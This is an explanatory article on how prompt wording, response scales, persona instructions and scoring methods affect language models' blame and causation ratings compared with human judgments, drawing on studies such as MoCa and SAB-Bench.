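# How prompt wording, response scales and persona instructions change language models' blame and causation ratings

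## What a blame or causation rating measures

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions in ordinary language. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving them the short stories, or vignettes, that psychologists use to study how people think about causes and fault. The researcher asks the model who caused the outcome or who deserves blame for it, then compares its answer with people's answers. Some researchers want to know whether the same considerations affect models' answers and people's. Others hope to use models in place of human participants, or worry about the advice models already give in everyday quarrels. All of them treat the answer to one prompt as a measurement, but that answer can change with the wording, answer options or instructions, even when the story stays the same.

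Take a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is on it. Billy is not allowed on, but he climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under the weight of the two of them. Did Billy cause the horse to break? Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, a collection of such stories from 24 cognitive science papers, report that people tend to answer yes. (The story never states that Suzy may ride, but readers take it that way.)

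### Four questions about one broken horse

Taken literally, "Did Billy cause it?" is about whether his climbing on was among the things that brought the damage about. The horse would have held if either child had not been on it, so a literal reader should say yes for both. "Was Billy *the* cause?" requires a choice between contributors, which psychologists call causal selection, and people tend to pick whoever broke a rule. Nie and colleagues are interested in selection, but their question has the literal form, and a "yes" alone does not show which reading the respondent had in mind.

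"Is Billy responsible?" is about whether he should answer for the damage, while "Is Billy to blame?" is about whether he deserves moral criticism for it. If Billy were four and nobody had explained the rule to him, his weight would contribute just as much to breaking the horse, but most people would presumably blame him less. If he had jumped on to pull Suzy clear of a loose cable, he might still be responsible for the broken horse, but hardly anyone would criticise him.

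Permissibility judgments differ again because they don't require a bad outcome. Even if the horse had held, one could ask whether it was morally all right for Billy to climb on. Nie and colleagues use permissibility judgments only for moral dilemmas, such as whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people.

Attribution theories in social psychology, which describe how people explain behaviour and assign fault, treat causation, responsibility and blame as distinct steps because each requires information that the previous one does not. In the account of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people first settle whether an agent caused the event; if no agent did, intention is irrelevant. If the agent acted intentionally, blame depends on how well the agent's reasons justify the act. If the agent acted unintentionally, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented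 the event and could have done so. Billy presumably did not mean to break anything, so the relevant facts are that he was required to stay off and could easily have done so. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar order from the older theories of Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner. Causation is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for blame.

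The ratings that Yu and colleagues collected show how much judgments of responsibility and blame can differ. Two social psychologists rated the people in a set of controlled stories on a four-step scale (no, low, medium, high). Where both raters agreed, the answer was "no" for 7.7% of the responsibility questions and 25.3% of the blame questions. Some of that gap may come from the guidelines, which told the raters that a responsible person can deserve less blame.

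*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's response to a later version of Malle's theory, questions the strict order. Spellman argues that judging blame may be a two-way, repeating process that draws on causal reasoning and on thoughts about what might have happened otherwise. The Billy story gives this view some support. According to Gerstenberg (2018), people hold someone more responsible the more pivotal that person's action was, but Billy and Suzy are equally pivotal, since removing either child would have saved the horse. People single out Billy because he broke the rule, so a judgment about fault seems to be affecting their answer about causes.

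"Responsible" is also the least settled of these words. Yu and colleagues treat responsibility as a step towards blame, whereas *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats moral responsibility as a combination of causality, blameworthiness and intention. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe how judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment depend to different degrees on what the wrongdoer intended, believed and wanted. A model can therefore call Billy responsible but not to blame without contradicting itself, and a study of blame ratings alone does not show how the same model would answer about causes.

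### From a story to a prompt

The same story can be put to a model in many different prompts. The experimenter has to pick the verb. Yu and colleagues ask to what extent a person should "be held responsible" in one question and "be blamed" in another. The experimenter also has to pick the response format. Some of the psychology experiments behind the Nie collection asked to what extent X caused Y, on a scale from "not at all" to "totally", and Nie and colleagues turned that into a yes/no question. Other choices are the order of the options, the number of steps on a scale, the words for its ends, and whether to allow an answer such as "not sure". The instructions can go in the user's message or in the system message, a separate text that sets up the conversation beforehand. The experimenter may also add a persona instruction before the question, telling the model to answer as, say, a liberal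 activist. Finally, the model can give its verdict at once or reason first.

Each combination of these choices is a prompt variant. With two verbs, two formats, two option orders and a choice between answering at once and reasoning first, the Billy story has sixteen variants, even with no changes to the story and no persona.

### How a researcher reads the answer

To produce an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling a die with an enormous number of sides, on which more likely words take up more sides.

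If the model's provider exposes the probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of sampling answers. Nie and colleagues did this for the older models in their study, rescaling the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.30 and "No" 0.10 after the Billy question. The rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which the researcher can compare with the share of people who said yes. Rescaling also discards the remaining 0.60, which went to other ways of starting the answer, perhaps "Both" or "It depends".

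These probabilities are often unavailable for chat models, so researchers record the label the model writes instead. Nie and colleagues counted a written "yes" as a probability of 1 and "not sure" as 0.5, and they warn against comparing the results with those from the older models. To extract the label, Yu and colleagues asked for the final answer in a marked box. They used the last valid box, so that an early answer in the reasoning would not count, or the last label word in the text if there was no box. Their match scores exclude responses with no usable label, so a model could score well even if many of its responses were excluded.

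The remaining way is to let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this with personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A second model sorted the free answers into five verdicts on who was at fault. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 by hand agreed on only 66.1%, or 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault. Some of the difference between free answers and labelled ones may therefore come from the sorting.

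Because of the random pick, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. How often this happens depends on the model and on its temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Nie and colleagues put a few stories to chat models ten times each at a high temperature and got the same answer every time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found more variation when they ran 2,939 conflicts three times each, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts across the three runs in 3.9% of conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 13.4%.

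That rate of self-disagreement is the noise floor, and we can attribute an effect to a change of wording only if it changes more verdicts than that. After trivial edits to the text, GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts, almost twice its floor, while DeepSeek V3 changed 8.2%, which is below its floor of 13.4%. This comparison is a little rough because the floor is based on three runs. It counts a story as unstable if any one of the three answers differs, but two answers drawn from a two-to-one split differ only two times in three. DeepSeek's 13.4% therefore corresponds to roughly 9% disagreement between single runs, which is only slightly above the 8.2% it changed after the edits.

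For a finer measure, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected fifteen answers for each story in a subset of 200 and computed the normalised entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K, where pₖ is the share of answers giving verdict k and K is the number of possible verdicts, here five. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, about the value for a story where fourteen answers agree and one differs, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

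### Which rewordings should make no difference

An equivalent rewording does not change the facts or the question, so it should not change a settled judgment. A clear example is changing "Did Billy cause the horse to break? Answer Yes or No" to end with "Answer No or Yes". Only the order of the options differs, so if the verdict flips more often between the two versions than it does when the same prompt is repeated, the order affected the verdict.

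"Is Billy to blame for the horse breaking?" is a different question from "Did Billy cause the horse to break?", even though the facts are the same. A respondent may sensibly answer the two differently, and counting that as instability would be a mistake. Many wording changes fall between rephrasing a question and asking a different one. "To what extent did Billy cause it?" keeps the verb but lets a respondent say "partly", while the yes/no version forces a decision about how much causing is enough for a yes.

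Edits to the story raise the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish edits that preserve the dilemma, such as a different time of day, from edits that add something a fair judge might use, such as a remark that the other person has done this kind of thing before. If an edit added that Billy had climbed on without permission twice last week, a harsher verdict might be a reasonable update or a response to the rhetoric, and the flip rate does not show which.

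A model's rating can also stay the same when it should change. Schröder and colleagues tested small edits that greatly change a sentence's meaning. In one sentence, a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average moral rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's only rose from −3.90 to −3.82. A robustness test that used only equivalent rewordings would not detect this failure.

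### Match, rank and error

After collecting answers from the model and from people, researchers need a score for how well the two agree. Percentage match is the share of cases in which model and people give the same answer. Rank correlation measures how similarly they order the cases, regardless of how high or low their ratings are. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). With n cases and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Mean error is the average distance between the model's answer and people's.

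These can differ widely. Here are invented blame ratings for three versions of the Billy story, coded as no = 0, low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billy may ride too | low | no | low | medium |
| Billy may not ride but has not heard the rule | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Billy knows the rule and climbs on anyway | high | medium | no | medium |
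| Percentage match | | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Mean error | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Model B has the highest percentage match, but it assigns Billy no blame in the case where people blame him most. Model A never gives the same answer as people, but it ranks the cases in exactly the same order. Model C has the smallest error because it answers "medium" in every case, so its ratings don't vary and can't be correlated with people's.

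Percentage match and mean error also rank real models differently. On the causation questions of Nie and colleagues, GPT-4 had the highest percentage match, 43.1%, but the much smaller Alpaca-7B had the lowest mean error, 0.28 against GPT-4's 0.44. Alpaca's match was 32.3%, roughly what guessing among the three categories (yes, no and ambiguous) would get. Sorting answers into categories can also turn a small difference into a mismatch. Nie and colleagues call a story ambiguous when the share or probability of yes is within ten points of 50%, so if 58% of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability of 62%, the two answers count as a mismatch despite being only four points apart.

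High correlations can be especially misleading, because a model that consistently rates higher or lower than people do can still correlate highly with them. Matthew Grizzard and his co-workers compared two ChatGPT models with 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). Across the 32 models that Yu and colleagues tested, the average match was better for responsibility than for blame (43.1% against 39.8%), but the rank correlation was better for blame (0.40 against 0.35). Whether models come closer to people on responsibility or on blame therefore depends on the score, although the two scores do not cover quite the same questions, because the rank correlation ranks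 the people within a story and so requires stories with several people to rate.

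## How wording, order and scales move people's own ratings

Percentage match, rank correlation and mean error all compare a model's ratings with a fixed set of human answers, collected with one wording, on one scale and usually in one sitting. People may answer differently when any of these changes, so a model whose ratings shift with the wording is unusual only if people's ratings don't shift under the same change.

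### What people hear in "cause"

People tend to single out rule-breakers like Billy, which psychologists call the norm effect. Knobe and Fraser gave one of the earliest demonstrations in 2008, with a story in which administrative assistants are allowed to take a receptionist's pens but professors are not. Professor Smith and an assistant both take pens, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People agreed much more that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

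Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, suspected that the effect depends on the verb. In their version, Smith and an assistant both go to look for a pen, but the story never says that either took one. Half the participants read that professors may use the pens, and half that they may not. Everyone rated two statements from 1 to 7. Agreement that Smith "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 when he had no permission and 3.70 when he did. Agreement that he "took a pen" averaged 5.82 without permission and 5.97 with it. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.90 for "caused" and 0.13 for "took". By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

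Taking a pen is a way of making something happen, so people seem to have made one causal judgment that ignored the rule and another that took it into account. Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that people mostly use "X caused Y" to assign responsibility. In their further experiments, the norm effect was again often missing with more specific verbs, but it appeared when the verb itself had a negative connotation.

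The pen experiment alone is weak support. The researchers excluded 55 of 126 participants for failing a comprehension check. That left about 35 per version, too few to rule out a modest effect on "took". Agreement with "took" was also close to 6 out of 7 in both versions, so ratings had little room to rise. Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge that the two statements differ in more than the verb. "Caused the problem" links Smith to a separate outcome that two people brought about together, while "took a pen" describes only his own act.

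Researchers disagree about why the norm effect occurs, and Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, set out four explanations. On the counterfactual view, a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if the agent had kept it. In one version, people judge a normal action by whether it was enough to produce the outcome, and an abnormal action by whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the desk held two pens, Smith had to take one for it to end up empty, but the assistant taking one was not enough to empty it. On this view, the norm effect is part of ordinary causal reasoning.

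Samland and Waldmann's pragmatic view is that the effect comes from how people understand the question. They argue that "cause" is ambiguous, and that people sometimes take "Did Smith cause the problem?" to ask whether he should be held responsible for it. In *Two Types of Typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) proposed a responsibility view instead. They think the everyday concept of causing includes responsibility, so people who single out Smith are using the word correctly. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2016) later argued that theories of everyday causal attribution should consider rules about what people ought to do and disregard what is merely typical.

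The bias view, which goes back to the psychologist Mark Alicke, is that "cause" is a purely descriptive word that people misapply. They want to blame the rule-breaker, so they exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame.

These explanations predict different effects of rewording. If people take the question to be about accountability, wording that clearly excludes accountability should shrink the norm effect. On the bias view it may not, because people can understand the question and still answer it unfairly. The explanations also differ on whether the human answer is right. If Alicke is correct, a respondent who shows no norm effect is doing better than most people.

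### One story at a time or two side by side

The responsibility and bias views both predict harsher ratings for rule-breakers, so a study can only tell them apart by varying a detail that has nothing to do with responsibility for the harm. Alicke tried this in 1992 with a story about a speeding driver who hits another car. People rated the driver as more of a cause if he was rushing home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing home to hide an anniversary present for them. Sytsma replied that readers also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, and driving ability is relevant to responsibility for a crash.

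Güver and Kneer used rules that are harder to defend as relevant. In their scenario, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. His cigarette ignites it, injuring several people. One version mentions no rule. In the others, Mark breaks a smoking ban, breaks a ban on going topless, or goes without the green cap that the organisers wanted everyone to wear for a world record attempt.

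In the first experiment, 195 people each read one version and rated Mark from 1 to 7. In the second, 287 people each rated the no-rule version and one of the rule-breaking versions, shown on the same page. The table gives the effect of each broken rule as Cohen's d.

| Rule that Mark breaks | Causation, one version | Causation, side by side | Blame, one version | Blame, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
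| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Among people who each read only one version, the missing cap raised causation ratings by almost half the spread between individuals, although no cap would have prevented the fire. This is hard to reconcile with the responsibility view, and also with the counterfactual view, since imagining Mark in a green cap does not change the outcome. Readers did not seem to be inferring a guilty mind either, because their ratings of what Mark knew and wanted did not differ reliably between versions. The pragmatic view can accommodate the result because it allows that people may give a moral answer to a causal question, whether or not that answer is sensible.

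With both versions on the page, the dress code and the cap stopped mattering. More than 70% of people gave identical causation, blame and responsibility ratings with and without the dress code, and more than 80% did so for the cap. The smoking ban still had a large effect. (The side-by-side figures divide by the spread of each person's own differences, which is a different yardstick, but with similar spreads in the two versions that could at most halve an effect.)

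Güver and Kneer take the collapse as evidence of a bias that people correct once they can see that the rule is irrelevant. That is plausible, but the side-by-side page also shows participants exactly what the experimenter changed, and some may have matched their ratings to avoid looking inconsistent. The no-rule version also always came first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of comparing from the effect of order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that people sometimes reverse their choices in moral choice tasks when the order or framing changes.

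### Ratings that bunch together

People's causation ratings mostly fall into clusters instead of spreading smoothly along the scale, which an average rating can hide. In *Are causal judgments graded?*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues reanalysed causation ratings from four earlier studies, three with written stories and one with video clips. The ratings fell into three clusters, which they call causal, non-causal and intermediate. In all four studies, a statistical test found clear evidence that the ratings had more than one peak. The video study used a continuous line instead of the seven or nine boxes used in the others, so the clusters don't come merely from having few boxes to tick.

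O'Neill and colleagues also rounded each rating to one of three levels and found that the rounded ratings accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the originals. But three equal bands would account for 89% of the variation even if ratings were spread evenly along the scale (1 − 1/3² = 8/9), so the separate peaks are better evidence.

When ratings cluster, the average can shift gradually even though no individual's rating does. Suppose ten people rate Smith 7 and ten rate him 1. The average is 4, although nobody thinks he was half a cause. If he then gets permission to take pens, and four people switch from 7 to 1, the average drops to 2.8. Four people have reversed their view and sixteen have not moved, but the average alone could suggest that everyone softened a little. O'Neill and colleagues think roughly this happens in real data, and that gradual effects describe the group rather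 than its members.

The answers in the middle can mean that people are unsure or that they think something is a weak cause. In the same group's experiments in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022), people gave more graded ratings when they were unsure and more all-or-nothing ratings when they were confident, but uncertainty did not account for all of the gradation. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) describes one of these experiments, in which varying numbers of businesses dump waste. When there were more polluters, people rated each as less of a cause without becoming less confident, and some were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause.

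A yes/no question has no middle option, so someone who is certain that a polluter contributed a little could answer either way, and someone who has no idea has to guess. If 60% of people say yes, that figure mixes these answers with firm convictions, and a researcher can't separate them without also having asked about confidence.

Some philosophers suspect that the scales create the gradation by prompting people to think in degrees. Illari and colleagues reply that the same patterns recur on sliders from 0 to 100 and on seven-point scales. For example, if winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six, the less probable event, as more of a cause. If either of two events would have been enough and both happen, they rate the more probable one higher. A scale seems unlikely to produce a pattern that reverses when the rules of the game change.

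That argument supports conclusions about which cause gets the higher rating. It does less to show that the level of the ratings is stable, and the level does seem to depend on the scale. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* describes two experiments in which people learned about a possible cause that made no difference to the outcome. People whose scale ran only upwards from zero gave higher average causal ratings than people who could also give negative answers. The upward scale doesn't let people answer that the cause prevents the outcome, and it puts the correct answer, zero, at the very end, where people may be reluctant to answer.

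These judgments were about a general relation learned over many trials, not about who caused one event. But if the same thing happens with stories, changing the scale could change the mean error between models and people without changing their rank correlation.

### The same people over two weeks

People also change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants were choosing whom to help, not rating blame or causation. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by features such as years of life gained and number of dependents, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

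When a pair had an obvious answer, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. Only one pair in the first study truly divided people, and they went against their own usual choice on it about 10% of the time. In the second study, they did so 12% to 14% of the time on the three pairs that divided opinion, and only 5 of the 52 people chose the same patient every time on all six pairs. The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across the studies.

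These percentages count departures from a person's usual choice, so they are not directly comparable with a model's noise floor. Given the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for the divisive pairs in the second study, two answers from the same person would differ roughly one time in five. That is roughly twice the rate for DeepSeek V3 on the Reddit conflicts, but it doesn't show that people are less reliable than models, because these kidney pairs were the ones that divided people, while the Reddit set presumably contains many easy cases. The kidney study also swapped the patients' positions, reordered their features and spread the repetitions over days, which makes consistency harder than when a model gets an identical prompt three times.

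Carelessness does not explain the inconsistency well. On the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). When asked to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights for each patient. On the divisive pairs, people's choices were less stable when the two totals were closer (the rank correlation between gap size and stability was 0.54). People mostly waver on close calls, so the overall rate of inconsistency depends on how many close calls a researcher includes.

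Other kinds of judgment shift in similar ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on whether an agent should sacrifice some people to save others. *Variability in causal judgments* reports that the same person's answers also vary substantially in a more abstract task, estimating how probable one event is given others that share a common cause. Neither result can be used to estimate how repeatable causation ratings are for a story like Billy's.

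### Giving people and models the same variants

A fair comparison gives people and models the same variants in the same arrangement. If each conversation with a model includes only one version of the festival story, the right comparison is with people who read one version each. If the prompt includes both versions, it is with people who read them side by side. A model whose ratings don't change with the green cap would resemble the people who read both versions, but not those who read only one.

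People and models also each need a baseline for how often their verdicts change when the same question is repeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people's verdicts change when they answer the identical question again and 25% change when they answer a reworded one, while the figures for a model are 3% and 12%. The model changes its verdict less often, so someone who wants a consistent adviser would prefer it. But rewording adds about nine points for the model and five for people, so a researcher studying whether wording matters more to models than to people would conclude that it does.

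The human data for this comparison are harder to collect. Someone who has just said whether Billy caused the horse to break will recognise the reworded question, but a model in a new conversation has no memory of the first one. Experimenters can hide the repeats among other cases and wait a few days, as Boerstler and colleagues did, or give each variant to a different group. Using separate groups shows how far the average moves but not how many individuals would have changed their answers, so it can't give a flip rate to compare with the model's.

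Averaging over variants can completely hide order effects. Wasson and colleagues adapted a human study and asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Averaged over six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with the same kinds of violation at the top and bottom as most people. But the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistent choices, differed between the two orders in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. We can't call that abnormal without knowing how often the same reversal changes individual people's rankings.

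## Benchmarks that score models against human answers

Benchmarks for causation and blame usually collect human answers once, with one wording, and score every model against them. A match of 43% means little unless we know what a model could score without reading the stories and how much its score changes when only the prompt changes. Researchers rarely report the score a model could get without the stories, but we can often calculate it from the counts they publish.

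### What a match is worth in MoCa

MoCa dates from 2023 and the models tested in it are long outdated, but it is one of the few collections with questions about causation itself. Nie and colleagues took 144 causation stories from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four more. They favoured pairs of causation stories in which a small change had clearly altered people's judgments in the original experiment, so a model that ignores the change will tend to get one of the pair wrong. They recruited people online in the US and UK and collected 25 yes/no answers per story.

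| | Causation | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Stories where most people answered yes | 48 | 23 |
| Ambiguous stories (40–60% yes) | 46 | 29 |
| Stories where most people answered no | 50 | 10 |
| Match from always giving the commonest label | 34.7% | 46.8% |
| Highest possible match without ever answering "not sure" | 68.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4's match | 43.1% | 41.9% |

The fourth and fifth rows follow from the counts above them. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models on both causation and permissibility, but a program that answered "not sure" to every dilemma would have scored higher than GPT-4 on permissibility. GPT-4 could also have answered "not sure", which counts as ambiguous, because the prompt for chat models allowed it.

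Conversely, a chat model that always answers yes or no cannot match people on the ambiguous stories, so it can't score above 53% on permissibility even if it matches them on all the others. The older models did not have this limit, because any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 counted as ambiguous.

Nie and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), but only for the unambiguous stories. The AUC is the chance that the model gives "yes" a higher probability for a randomly chosen story where most people answered yes than for one where most answered no, with ties counting as half. Guessing and constant answers both score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on permissibility, so unlike a constant answer, it could partly tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Many of its mismatches with human answers probably came from giving a definite answer where people were split.

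On causation, GPT-4's AUC was 0.61, below the 0.67 of text-davinci-003, an older model whose answers matched human answers less often. Misreading does not seem to explain GPT-4's mismatches. When the researchers asked four models to each explain ten of their mismatched causation answers, GPT-4 never got the facts of the story wrong, while the much smaller text-curie-001 did so in eight of the ten.

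The human labels are also noisy. If the public is evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 people will fall outside the 40–60% band about 23% of the time, and the story will wrongly get a firm label. A model that correctly answers that people are split would then lose the point. With only 62 dilemmas, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points either side of GPT-4's 41.9% (the researchers report 8.9), so the gap between GPT-4 and the constant answer could be chance.

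### Twenty-five personas and one consequentialist

Nie and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the stories fixed. They used two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which exposed the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

In one experiment, a persona instruction such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist" came before the story. The 25 personas came from a published set of invented members of online communities, limited to communities whose members mostly had political views. Another experiment used a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer to search for a better prompt. The program showed the model five stories with people's answers, attributed the answers to someone called James, and had the model complete the sentence "James is a ...". It generated 200 completions and kept the one that made the human answers to the examples most probable.

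| Prompt | Causation match (text-davinci-003) | Permissibility match (text-davinci-002) | Permissibility AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 41.3% | 32.3% | 0.67 |
| Average over 25 personas | 39.7% | 28.9% | 0.55 |
| Best persona | 42.7% | 37.1% | 0.58 |
| Worst persona | 37.2% | 18.5% | 0.58 |
| Prompt found by search | 40.6% | 40.4% | 0.46 |

Permissibility scores varied by 18.6 points across the personas, and causation scores by only 5.5. Nie and colleagues conclude that causation judgments do not vary much with the persona, but the scores show only that agreement with people varies little. Two personas can match people on the same number of stories while answering many stories differently, and the researchers do not report a flip rate.

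Another analysis by Nie and colleagues suggests that the causation answers did change with the prompt. For each factor in the stories, they subtracted the average probability of "yes" when the factor was absent from the average when it was present. For abnormal events, such as a broken rule, the difference was about 25 percentage points among people. In the models, this difference shifted significantly with the prompting method, even though agreement with human answers hardly changed. The prompt therefore affected how strongly norms influenced a model's answers, which many of these stories were written to measure. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough, because the stories come from different experiments and abnormal events may occur alongside other features.

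There is no obvious reason why the best and worst personas ranked where they did. On causation, the best was a Republican fed up with the party, and the worst was a woman who likes to party until sunrise. On permissibility, the best was "a really cool guy" and the worst was an anti-vaccine activist. Comparing only the best and worst of 25 personas also exaggerates the spread, since some of them are extreme by luck. The best persona's 37.1% on permissibility is the same score a model would get by answering yes to every dilemma.

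In the search, the prompt "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts only by their results) raised text-davinci-002's permissibility match from 32.3% to 40.4%, but the model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Both can happen because the AUC leaves out the 29 ambiguous dilemmas. A prompt that moves more of the model's probabilities towards the middle will produce more matches on those dilemmas, even if the model gets worse at telling which of the others people accept. Only ten dilemmas had a clear "no", so the AUC is imprecise and the true fall may be smaller. Still, these results give no evidence that the new prompt made the model's moral distinctions more like people's.

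The two match scores also seem to cover different dilemmas. Nie and colleagues left the five training examples out of the search results, and 40.4% fits a total of 57 dilemmas, not 62. Even if all five excluded dilemmas were ambiguous, answering "not sure" to the remaining 57 would score 42.1%, which is still higher than the optimised prompt's 40.4%.

Nie and colleagues point out that people are not consequentialists, and warn against inferring from the best-scoring prompt that they are. In one dilemma, participants overwhelmingly said it was not permissible to kill five children of a particular race in an orphanage during the Second World War to save hundreds of others.

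For text-davinci-003, the search nearly wrote the answers into the prompt. One of its top-ranked descriptions of James calls him a utilitarian and adds that "his answer to all of the questions is yes". This raised the match with human answers on permissibility from 20.2% to 33.3%, still below the 37.1% that answering yes every time would achieve.

The search found no useful prompts for causation. Its prompts described James as a very honest person, a good student or a trustworthy source. Agreement with human answers went from 37.8% to 38.5% for text-davinci-002 and from 41.3% to 40.6% for text-davinci-003. None of the causation prompts that Nie and colleagues list mentions rules or norms, so five examples were apparently too few for the search to pick up that these are why people single out someone like Billy.

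### Responsibility and blame on SAB-Bench

MoCa has no blame ratings. SAB-Bench (Yu et al., 2026) labels responsibility and blame separately, but the labels come from two psychologists rather than a crowd. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and chooses that one anyway. The soldier under him also knows, but the general does not. The workers are injured. The benchmark has separate questions about each man's responsibility and blame.

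The benchmark combines controlled stories like this one with rewritten conflicts from Reddit, all in both English and Chinese. Yu and colleagues removed 1,161 of the original 8,800 questions because the two experts disagreed on them. They acknowledge that the remaining 7,639 are therefore probably easier than average.

Thirty-two models answered every question under four prompts. The direct prompt asked only for the label. Another asked for a step-by-step analysis before the label. The self-reflection prompt asked for an initial answer, a review of it and a final answer. The theory-guided prompt told the model to consider intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligation before judging.

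| Prompt | Average match | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.5% | 0.373 |
| Step by step | 43.1% | 0.397 |
| Self-reflection | 40.3% | 0.337 |
| Theory-guided | 41.9% | 0.387 |

These averages over all models and both questions differ by less than three percentage points, but some individual models' scores varied much more. Kimi-K2.5 matched 49.7% of the blame labels with self-reflection and 58.5% with the theory-guided prompt. The prompt can also change which model scores higher. On responsibility, Step-3.7-flash matched more labels than MiMo-v2.5 when both reasoned step by step (58.5% to 55.6%), but fewer with the theory-guided prompt (51.5% to 58.8%).

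Google's small Gemma3-1B made one of the biggest jumps, from matching 16.1% of the responsibility labels when it answered directly to 39.1% when it reasoned step by step. But its rank correlation rose only from 0.07 to 0.11, so it was hardly better at telling who in a story was more responsible. It may have switched to a more common label. The experts answered "high" to 42.7% of all the responsibility questions, so a model that always answered "high" would have matched more labels than Gemma did with either prompt.

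The average match is higher for responsibility (43.1%) than for blame (39.8%), partly because the same label counts show that blame labels are more spread out and so harder to match by luck. Always answering "high" would match 42.7% of the responsibility labels but only 31.5% of the blame labels. The average model beat that baseline by only 0.4 points on responsibility and by about eight points on blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that blame is harder because it takes a finer judgment of moral severity and excuses. That may also be true, but Grok-4.3, one of the strongest models in the study, matched more of the blame labels (60.0%) than the responsibility labels (56.0%).

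The spread of the labels probably also helps explain why rank correlation is higher for blame than for responsibility. Rank correlation covers only the controlled stories, where the experts divided their blame labels almost evenly over the four steps but gave "high" to 38% of the responsibility questions and "no" to only 8%. When more people in a story share a label, there is less of an order for a model to recover. The measure is also coarse because each story has only two or three people to rank. For three people without ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

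A model can also get the order right and the labels wrong because nobody has told it what the labels mean. The two experts worked from written definitions, in which "medium" responsibility meant a substantial contribution limited by, for instance, a lack of knowledge or control. They also practised on a pilot set and asked the researchers about unclear cases. The models received only the words "high", "medium", "low" and "no". If a model applies "high" at a slightly lower level of responsibility than the experts do, it loses matches across the stories even when it ranks the people in each story in the same order.

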